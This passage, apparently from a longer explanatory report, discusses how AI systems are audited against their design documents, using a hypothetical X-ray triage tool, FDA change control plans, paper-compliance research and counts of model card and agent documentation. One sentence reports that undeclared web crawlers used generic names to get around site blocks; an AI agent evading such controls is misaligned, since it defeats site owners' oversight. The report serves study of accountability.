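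| Risks | "Errors are handled appropriately" | If the tool cannot read a scan, it alerts a radiographer within 60 seconds in at least 99% of cases on a normal hospital network |
| Operational limits | "For use with supported equipment" | The tool refuses every scan from a scanner that is not on the list |

An auditor would check the claim about techniques against the code and weights, and the claim about data against the training records. To check the claim about risks, the auditor would have to run a behavioural test, sending the tool damaged files and timing the alerts.

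The right measure and threshold depend on the use. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that software for assessing job applications needs different requirements from software that inspects car bodies. Their assessment catalogue starts with a risk analysis, then sets objectives and criteria, and then covers the measures the developer has taken. This order is sensible because a developer who has already seen the test results will be tempted to choose a threshold just below them.

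### A worked example: the X-ray tool

Suppose the company behind the X-ray tool promises in its design document that the tool flags at least 92% of urgent scans, overall and in every age group, and rejects scans from unlisted scanners. An auditor collects 1,000 urgent scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data, runs the tool on them and reads the code.

| Promise | Finding | 95% interval | Result |
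|---|---|---|---|
| At least 92% flagged overall | 945 of 1,000 (94.5%) | 92.9% to 95.8% | Pass |
| At least 92% flagged in every age group | 84 of 100 among patients over 80 (84%) | 75.6% to 89.9% | Fail |
| Refuses unlisted scanners | The code accepts every scanner | Not needed | Fail |

The interval allows for luck in the choice of scans. It is a Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 100%. If the tool flags a proportion p of n scans, the ends of the interval are

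(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The whole overall interval lies above 92%, so the auditor can accept the first promise. For patients over 80, the whole interval lies below 92%. A tool that really flagged 92% of urgent scans in this group would do this badly in only about six samples out of a thousand.

The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because most of the patients are aged 80 or under. The tool flagged 861 of their 900 urgent scans, or 95.7%.

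If the tool had flagged 93 of the 100 scans from the oldest patients, the interval would run from 86.3% to 96.6%. Because that range includes 92%, the auditor could not say whether the promise was true. If the tool flags 95% of the scans in a sample, the sample must contain about 315 scans for the whole interval to lie above 92%. The company should therefore state in the document how many scans each group's test needs and what happens if the result is unclear.

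The auditor needs no statistics to check the scanner promise, since accepting a single unlisted scanner breaks it. They could easily have missed this fault with behavioural tests alone, because all 1,000 scans might have come from listed scanners. The fault is serious because, as the experiment with retinal photographs showed, a model's good score on familiar equipment is weak evidence of how it will perform on an unfamiliar machine.

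Now suppose the company had written that the tool "offers high sensitivity across patient groups and is intended for supported scanners". The auditor could hardly deny that a sensitivity of 94.5% is high. The wording sets no minimum for any group, and "intended for" could mean that the hospital is responsible for using a supported scanner. The tool would probably pass the audit even though it misses 16 of every 100 urgent scans from patients over 80.

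A company that writes precise promises can fail an audit that a competitor with the same tool passes by writing vaguer ones, unless the regulator rejects vague claims before the audit starts.

Even in the precise document, the company promised nothing about false alarms, so a tool that flagged every scan would fulfil the 92% promise. That tool would be useless, because the queue would stay in its original order. A regulator might have noticed this omission by asking what the worst tool matching the document would look like.

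After failing the audit, the company could improve the tool or rewrite the document to exclude patients over 80. Rewriting the document would make the system match it on age. But the regulator would then have to decide whether the law allows an emergency tool that excludes the oldest patients, and the company would have to make the tool refuse their scans.

### Retraining and the predetermined change control plan

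If the company retrains the model on more scans from elderly patients, the audit results no longer apply, because the weights have changed even if the code hasn't. The tool might now do better for patients over 80 and worse for patients in their forties.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers plan for changes to a device with a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

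The FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI devices says that a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update.

For the X-ray tool, the plan might allow retraining every three months on new scans from listed scanners. The company could release a new version only if the whole 95% interval lay above 92% in every age group and false alarms had not increased. If a version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. A version that also read CT scans would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

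The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but the FDA's guidance gives more detail about how the manufacturer should test them. The plan sets rules for all later versions of the model, so the regulator does not have to reread the document after each update. Under the plan, the manufacturer normally still has to show that each new version follows those rules.

If the company uses the same 1,000 scans every quarter and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the adjustments will gradually fit the model to those scans, so each test needs fresh ones. Better still, the company could follow the order that Liang and colleagues use and commit to the new weights before an auditor chooses the scans.

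The guidance also allows plans in which a device adapts to each site, so hospitals can end up with different models, each of which would need its own test. With five age groups and about 315 urgent scans in each, a hospital would need more than 1,500 urgent scans per update, which a small hospital might take years to collect. For small hospitals, a single shared model is much easier to check.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the X-ray tool, one condition could be that the fingerprint of the weights stays the same. The hospital's computer could compare the installed model's fingerprint with the one in the latest signed test result and block any untested version.

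## Why documents can replace the thing they describe

The company behind the X-ray tool failed its audit on promises that were precise enough for the auditor to test. It could avoid failing next year by writing a vaguer design document, without changing the tool. This would be paper compliance, in which a company meets a rule in its documents without changing the system or practice behind them.

Scholars of accounting, employment law and food safety have described several ways a document can replace the thing it describes. The differences matter because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, an independent auditor is little help if the document contains nothing to test.

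### Vague promises are safer

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies rules that make companies analyse their own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. A requirement to write a design document is similar. Coglianese and Lazer expect some companies to write the plan that costs them least, even if another would be better for the public. A company may also leave out a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, particularly if it would be expensive to fix. But regulators ask for plans because companies know about hazards that inspectors would miss, so the omissions are likely to be where the plan would have been most useful.

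The incentive grows when the law holds a developer to its words, as Malta does by letting the English description prevail over the code.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Goodman and Trehu, shows how a company can do well when judged by its own stated goals. They use "audit-washing" for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance, so that the company gets credit for work it hasn't done. They also distinguish an audit, which uses outside standards, from an assessment, which compares a company with its own goals. The US Federal Trade Commission often makes companies obtain such assessments after privacy violations. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against the company in cases suggesting it had broken wiretapping law. Both could be true, since a company can meet its own privacy goals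 and still break the law.

A regulator can respond by specifying what a document must contain at a minimum. Coglianese and Lazer compare two American rules on chemicals. Massachusetts asks companies to evaluate "appropriate" ways of using fewer toxic substances, and an inspector may find it hard to say what is appropriate. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that written operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards, so a company that leaves one out has plainly broken the rule.

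But very detailed rules take away the flexibility that was the reason for letting companies write their own plans. Regulators can also require things that nobody knows how to do, and a company can still write a document about its efforts to do them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns that rules written without regard to feasibility may end up as "window dressing". It gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Experts dispute whether these work reliably for text.

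Another response is to punish false statements, as California and New York do for the largest developers. But heavier penalties could push developers towards vaguer wording unless the regulator also requires checkable claims.

### Files are easier to check than systems

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Auditors can't easily observe whether a hospital treats people well, so they look at its procedures and records. Power argues that organisations respond by making themselves auditable, producing the records that auditors need. A hospital's records can therefore be in order even if it treats patients badly.

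Documents can replace the thing they describe even when everyone is honest. Coglianese and Lazer describe American food rules from the 1990s that required processors to identify the points where contamination could occur and set a limit for each. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and chose one product line to examine. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork.

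Department of Agriculture inspectors were on site at meat plants all the time and could see whether a plant was following its plan, but most lacked the training in microbiology to tell whether the plan was any good. The two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

So an auditor needs both access to the system and the knowledge to judge it. Checking behavioural claims is easier for an AI auditor than for the fish inspector, because the auditor can run 1,000 scans through the X-ray tool on any afternoon. For other claims, such as who labelled the training scans, the auditor can check only the developer's own records.

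Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, allows that auditing may add value and does not conclude that it necessarily damages what it examines. This seems right for software, where a developer who has to keep signed test reports for an auditor may notice a bad result that would otherwise have stayed on an engineer's laptop.

### Visible structures that pass for compliance

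American law often treats companies more leniently if they have an "effective" compliance programme, usually a code of conduct, staff training and a way to report problems. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that any company can copy these features and that courts struggle to tell afterwards whether they worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a programme and carry on. Honest companies have to buy one too, because a court may punish them severely if an employee breaks the law and they don't have one.

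Krawiec also explains how such structures become the accepted standard. A legislature passes a vague law, and companies ask lawyers and consultants what it requires. These advisers tend to recommend the policies and training they sell. As more companies adopt these measures, the measures start to look like normal practice. Judges and regulators, who have little time and often lack expertise, then accept them as compliance, and a company without them looks negligent.

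The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's idea of compliance comes from the organisations it regulates. *When organizations rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that judges in American discrimination cases relied more on employers' policies and procedures as these became common.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) covers 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students recorded every time a judge treated a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously asking whether the policy worked. Employers were much more likely to win when judges did this. In one case, the employer's policy told a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer because "any reasonable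 policy will do".

The numbers don't prove that the policies swayed the judges. A judge who had already decided that the employee's evidence was weak might mention the employer's policy as one more reason. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case and the judge's politics, but these controls don't fully account for how strong each employee's case was.

It is also unclear whether the structures work. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it deterred illegal conduct. In one, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. Companies may adopt programmes because they have been in trouble, so this doesn't show that the programmes do harm, but it weakens the case for reducing a penalty because a programme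 exists.

Some structures do better. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers that promised the federal government they would hire or promote specific numbers of women and minorities by set dates. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, whereas diversity training did little. The agreements seem to have worked better because someone could hold the employer to a result.

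Courts can also check whether a company follows its own policy. In a 1986 case, a power company said that its rule against employing relatives prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court read the rule, found that it did not cover her promotion, noted that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled in her favor. An AI regulator could likewise ask how many releases a developer's risk committee has delayed, and why.

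The EU's harmonised standards could make this problem worse if they mainly describe committees and procedures, because authorities would then have to presume that these are enough. Standards that set tests and error rates would avoid this.

### The company chooses and pays the auditor

Applicants in Malta and vendors under the Common Criteria hire their own auditors. Coglianese and Lazer think private auditors are probably at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors, because they want to keep their clients. The regulator must then find out whether the company broke the rules and, if so, whether the auditor should have noticed.

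Private auditors also have advantages. They can specialise in one kind of system, and they add to an inspectorate that is usually too small. If audits are voluntary, the companies that decline them may be the riskier ones, so the government can use refusals to decide where to send its own inspectors. An auditor also has a reputation to protect, although this matters only if customers can tell a strict auditor's certificate from a lenient one's.

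Auditors can criticize the company that pays them. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer. In their 89-page report in 2020, they called the company's decision to leave up some of President Trump's posts one of several "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the auditors had no standard fixed in advance, and nobody could make Facebook follow their recommendations. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said it would not make every change they wanted. Independence settles only part of the question of who should conduct an audit. Goodman and Trehu use the case to argue that the law should settle that question, along with what the audit covers, why it is done and which standards it uses.

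The usual proposal is for a regulator or another third party to assign the auditor and pay them from a common fund, as researchers have tried with pollution auditors in India. The auditor then no longer fears losing a client, but may still lack the skill to test a learned model and still has to work from the developer's document.

### The case for making companies write plans

Coglianese and Lazer describe many of these weaknesses but still defend what they call management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan. A regulator can instead tell companies which technology to use, which works if the companies are alike, or set a required result, which works if inspectors can measure it cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring planning makes sense where companies differ and results are hard to measure, because companies know their own equipment, staff and weak points better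 than any inspector does.

Writing a plan can also change what a company does. In their model, a company pays a cost C to investigate its hazards and plan. Only then does it learn M, its net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. The expected penalty is P₁ for not planning and P₂ for planning but not acting. Once the company has a plan, it will act if

M > −P₂.

Before that, it will plan if

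E(M) − C > −P₁,

where E(M) is what it expects to gain or lose at the second stage.

Suppose a company doesn't plan because looking for improvements seems too expensive, even though it would have found a profitable one. A penalty for not planning is then enough, because the company will make the improvement once it knows about it. Massachusetts relied on this when it required companies to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states without such a law also had larger falls than the national average.

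Enforcing the plan can discourage companies from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving, so a company expects to gain $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million, the company expects to lose $100,000 by planning. If planning costs $50,000, the company will plan only if the expected penalty for not planning is above $150,000. A developer of triage software who must repair every weakness it documents has the same reason not to test the software on patients with rare diseases. The regulator therefore has to require the tests as well as the repairs.

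The best evidence in defence of planning rules comes from meat and poultry. After the rules took effect, Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Yet when officials reviewed 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. So bad documents don't prove that a rule has failed. However, the same reform also set limits on Salmonella, and there was no comparison group, so the fall in contamination doesn't prove that planning worked.

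Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that similar methods can help in environmental policy but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main approach. Coglianese and Lazer's own reasoning implies that a regulator should set a required result wherever it can measure one cheaply. For the X-ray tool, that includes the share of urgent scans it misses. Planning is more useful for dangers that are rare or hard to measure, such as a hospital coping poorly when the tool fails overnight.

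### What would count as evidence

Almost any scandal in which the paperwork was in order can be made to fit these theories. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) reports that critics accused his original book of "sampling on the dependent variable", meaning choosing cases because they show the effect. Comparisons are more useful than even a large collection of scandals, which can't show how often audits fail because nobody writes up the audits that worked.

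| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague promises are safer | Documents become vaguer once audits or penalties begin | Developers volunteer thresholds they could miss, and keep them after missing them |
| Files are easier to check than systems | Direct tests find serious faults that audits of the records missed | Audits of the records find about as many serious faults as direct tests |
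| Visible structures pass for compliance | Regulators accept policies and committees without asking about results, and companies that have them do no better | Companies with these structures have fewer faults than similar companies without them, as measured by outsiders |
| Payment makes auditors lenient | Auditors report more real faults when a third party assigns and pays them | Their reports are equally accurate under both arrangements |
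| Having to write a plan changes behaviour | Developers fix faults they found while writing, and their systems improve more than similar ones outside the rule | Documents get longer and the systems stay the same |

A single case can still help separate the explanations if the records are good enough. Suppose the X-ray tool passes an audit and then misses a collapsed lung in an 85-year-old. One miss proves little, since even a tool that catches the promised 92% of urgent scans will miss some. But if an investigation finds that the tool catches only 84% in that age group, the investigator should read the design document. If it contains no promise about older patients, the fault lies in the drafting. If it promises 92% and the auditor only confirmed that a test report was on file, the auditor checked the file instead of the tool. If the auditor ran the test, saw 84% and left it out of the report,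 the investigator should ask who paid for the audit. And if the regulator saw the 84% but approved the tool because the company had a risk committee, the regulator accepted the committee in place of a result.

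## What published documents contain and how they come to be written

An investigator can read a design document this way only if the developer wrote something about the fault. Several research teams have counted how often developers do. They mostly study public documents, because outsiders rarely see the files that companies send to regulators.

### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a document that accompanies a trained model and describes its training, test results, intended uses and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, partly inspired by nutrition labels on food. A datasheet describes a data set in a similar way. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the name from the electronics industry, where engineers use datasheets to look up what a component does and what conditions it can withstand.

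Both formats were voluntary at first, and a developer can publish a model card without anyone's approval. Even so, writing such a document can reveal faults. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) mentions work documenting BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, that uncovered copyright problems, duplicates and unmarked biases.

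The same study found that in July 2022, about 40% of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, had a card with anything in it. For data sets, the share was 28%. A random sample of 378 model cards contained few metrics, caveats or recommendations.

### A count of 32,111 cards

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for words that indicate the usual sections.

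| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but only about one in six included a section on how well it worked, and about as many included one on its limitations. Developers of popular models did better, but fewer than half of their model cards had an evaluation section. Over time, training sections became more common, while sections on evaluation and limitations became rarer.

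Environmental sections also became more common, mainly because software wrote them. In 542 of the 639 cards that had one, the text came from a model-building tool that writes part of the card automatically. Regulators could encourage the same automation for other facts that a computer can record, such as the version of a data set or the fingerprint of the weights. It won't work for a model's limitations, because somebody has to look for those first.

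Many sections contained little that an auditor could use. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by theme and found test results in only 27% of the evaluation sections. These tended to be figures for a whole test set, which would hide a weakness like the X-ray tool's with patients over 80. Only 8% of the sections on uses warned against misuse. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but gives an auditor nothing to test.

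Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether a better card makes a model more popular. They chose 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no card, or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote new cards averaging 597 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. It then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards to allow for general trends:

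effect = change for models with new cards − change for the other models.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the other models, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval from 10.6% to 47.5%), while the other models showed no clear change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The holiday explains little, because it fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. One or two sudden successes could also raise the average of a group of only 16 models. The trial is therefore weak evidence that cards attract users, and it does not show whether those users chose more suitable models.

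Each card took about 40 minutes, which is long enough to collect what people already know about a model but hardly long enough to test it. A developer could likewise fill in every heading of a design document without learning anything new about the system.

These figures describe 2022, and more recent cards look fuller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% named uses the model was unsuitable for. The weakest category was interpretability, or how people can make sense of the model's answers. Fewer than 20% of cards covered it in detail. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of cards, since Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those for models that hardly anyone used.

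### Summaries of medical devices

When the FDA authorises an AI medical device, the public can read a summary of the evidence. Because the FDA has reviewed that evidence, one might expect the summaries to be more complete than model cards.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries for 691 devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023, so most of the documents are old even though the study is recent.

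| Item | Summaries that reported it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Number of participants or cases | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Separate results by sex, age or other group | 8.7% |
| Possible risks to health | 6.1% |
| Demographic make-up of the people studied | 4.5% |

Information about risks and the people behind the data was missing most often. Reporting improved in some ways after 2021. The share of summaries that gave separate results for different groups rose from 2.5% to about 19%, but the share that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

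Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, repeated the exercise for all 168 devices authorised in 2024. Nearly 46% of the summaries reported participants' sex, race or ethnicity. Race or ethnicity alone appeared in 15.5%, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023.

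Only 29% gave both sensitivity (the share of ill patients a device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). However, these measures don't apply to some devices, such as those that sharpen images, so not all of the other 71% left out something they should have reported.

Only 28 of the 168 summaries mentioned a predetermined change control plan. The FDA didn't publish its final guidance on these plans until December of that year, so later years will be a fairer test.

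Similar gaps appear outside the FDA's summaries. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 study of 14 healthcare products, found specified inputs and outputs for all of them. It found a public summary of the method for only seven, the source of the training data for five, and an explanation of how people had labelled the data for three.

The FDA can see material that the public can't, so a gap in a public summary doesn't prove that the FDA lacked the evidence. But sometimes there may be no study to summarise. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of these trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The researchers relied on links on the FDA's pages, so they would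 have missed any trial that a manufacturer had registered but not linked.

In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a summary can contain plenty of technical detail and still give outsiders little to assess. This is plausible because a summary could list every electrical safety standard a scanner meets without mentioning which patients it was tested on.

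### The largest model developers

Model cards from the biggest AI companies are now far longer than the ones Liang and colleagues measured, which averaged 191 words. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online guide to 28 recent cards, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. An auditor still needs to know whether these longer cards cover the right subjects.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build general-purpose models on 100 transparency indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. For example, one indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat the company's risk tests.

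The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

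So the biggest gap for these companies is data, rather than risks. Copyright lawsuits probably contribute, since a precise list of sources would help the people suing.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall does not show that companies became that much more secretive, because only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues also made some of the old ones stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", and now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

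A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it. For instance, a developer that rents computers may not know how much electricity they used. This is fair to the developer, but it means that a point does not always represent a fact an auditor can check.

### AI agents

The gap in safety information is widest for AI agents. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of information about agents' capabilities but little about their safety. The index's second edition covers fewer agents in more depth.

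*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The team looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

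Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the entries in the other fields. Claude Code had information in all eight, whereas the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in only one.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Tools for building business agents | 66% |
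| Browser agents | 60% |
| Chat agents | 44% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, which is similar to a model card but longer. Other developers often relied on documents about the underlying model. Those documents are a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so testing whether a model gives bad financial advice won't show whether an agent can empty a bank account.

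### Filled fields and true ones

Counting completed fields doesn't show whether the entries are true. For example, Perplexity publishes the names its web software uses to identify itself, which counts as disclosure. But Staufer and colleagues also report that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, documented undeclared crawlers that used generic names to get around blocks.

A statement of purpose can be just as unreliable as a guide to practice. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that nearly a fifth of the AI devices on the American market were advertised as having capabilities that the FDA's authorisation didn't cover. The official documents for these devices stated a purpose, but a hospital that relied on the advertising would have expected something else.

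Empty fields can be misleading too. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the others may have unpublished ones. A regulator with access to internal files would find some of the missing information, and probably some mistakes in what was published.

With those limits in mind, the counts are fairly consistent. Developers usually say what a system is for and often describe its techniques, at least in outline, but they say much less about its risks and limitations. Coverage of data falls in between, because many developers on Hugging Face describe how they trained their models, while the largest companies say little about their data sources.

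Documents often omit a model's risks. Leaving them out is safer for the developer, but it may also happen because finding risks takes extra work, whereas the developer already knows the model's architecture from building it. Counting empty fields can't establish which reason matters more.

### Why developers leave gaps

Developers mostly cite a lack of time to explain gaps in their documentation. Verma and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that developers in a fast-moving industry often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary. Records of how they created and processed data are especially poor. Healthcare has clearer documentation rules and stricter enforcement.

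Difficulty must matter as well as time if one person can write a model card in 40 minutes. Liang and colleagues mention a Hugging Face study of its own users, which found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. A developer can copy the training settings from a file, but describing limitations requires imagining what other people will do with the model and then testing it.

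For some systems, no single company knows enough to write the whole design document. HubSpot, for instance, lets businesses build agents from templates but can't foresee everything they will do with them. Those businesses, in turn, have no way to inspect the underlying model. A document for one of these agents would need contributions from both, and probably from the company that trained the model too.

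The companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave other reasons. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. This last argument is weak because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

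Such answers may also be self-serving, which is the main problem with asking people about their own practice. A company is more likely to tell researchers that its team is busy than that it wants to hide where its data came from. Developers may describe their record-keeping as more careful than it is, even in a confidential interview.

Companies' responses to requests for information are more reliable evidence. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies wrote reports about themselves, and each disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. Much of the missing information therefore already existed inside the companies. But the reports are voluntary, and the number of companies that agreed to write one fell from 14 to seven in 2025.

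### When developers write and who reads

Some documents are written long after the decisions they describe. The 42 models in the Hugging Face trial dated from 2021 or 2022, and users had been downloading them before anyone wrote a proper model card. Companies in the transparency index report on a flagship model they have already released.

A document written late can still warn users, but it can no longer help the developer choose better data or set a threshold before seeing the test results. It also depends on what people remember. If nobody recorded who labelled a set of scans, the developer may be unable to find out a year later, and should then leave that field empty but might guess.

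It is harder to say who reads the documents. Liang and colleagues measured downloads, but a person can download a model without opening its card. Lui and Wang list hospitals, patient advocates, educators and researchers among those who can easily get the FDA's summaries, but access doesn't mean they use them. The intended readers also need different information. A nurse needs to know when to distrust an answer, while an auditor needs the test data and the version number.

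### What auditors lack

Auditors need records that most public documents don't contain. Verma and colleagues summarise research that reports missing system logs, unexplained irregularities in data processing, and poor records of quality checks and labelling. Labelling problems are particularly common in data from outside suppliers. Auditors also have no agreed measure of whether a data set is good enough.

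Internal auditors can see more than external auditors, but the public doesn't regard them as independent, and their companies rarely share the results. External auditors are more credible but may not get the data they need. If they arrive only after release, a fault they find may already have harmed people.

Better documents would solve only part of this problem, because some of the missing information is about people. For example, a document might state that a nurse reviews every low-priority case, but only the nurses know whether they have time to do it.

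### A procedure that includes interviews

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside assessors question the people involved with a system as well as examine its data, models and test results. It calls this assurance, a term from accounting. In the paper's usage, an audit looks for failures in a finished system, whereas assurance also covers how people built it, can begin during development, and is meant to help them improve it.

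Their prototype has four components.

| Component | What the assessor does with it |
|---|---|
| Responsibility matrix | Establishes who should do what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after release |
| Interview questions | Asks managers, designers, developers, users and others whether they did their part |
| Maturity matrix | Rates the process and its results at each stage against good practice |
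| Report template | Sets out the findings and recommends improvements |

Suppose the design document for the X-ray tool says that two radiologists labelled every training scan. An assessor who only reads documents would look for a record with two names on it, but one using this procedure could also talk to the radiologists. If one of them remembers that in busy weeks the second radiologist signed without labelling the scans, the assessor knows to recheck the labels from those weeks.

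People may still give a flattering account of their own work, but the procedure involves questioning groups with different interests, which reduces this problem. A radiographer who has to deal with the tool's mistakes has little reason to defend the company's testing. The assessor can also compare what people say with the data and test results.

Earlier procedures that covered a system from start to finish dealt with internal company audits or with New York City's bias audit law. Kim and colleagues wanted theirs to work in many kinds of organisation, so they tried it on two very different systems, one that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance about the design.

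The researchers report early evidence that the procedure is usable in both settings and can find problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that it must be flexible and that its timing matters. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own design. The experts could say whether the procedure looked useful, but they weren't using it to find faults. Without a comparison group of assessors who had only the documents, the trials can't show how many extra faults the interviews revealed.

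If a regulator made the procedure compulsory, people might become more guarded in interviews, since an honest answer could cost their employer a certificate.

Kim and colleagues treat the claim that a good process leads to a good system as a widely accepted premise and do not try to prove it. They say that a proper test would require following systems in many fields over time. Such a test would be worth doing, because Krawiec found little evidence for the similar premise behind compliance programmes.

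## Experiments on auditors, documents and automated checks

The best experiment on whether auditors tell the truth is a two-year trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). From 1996, the state required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the water and air, and reported to the state regulator. As in Malta, the company chose and paid the auditor.

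Under the rules, auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while taking the measurements properly cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all of them.

### The Gujarat trial

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers changed how audits worked at about half of the plants, chosen at random.

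| | Usual system | Trial |
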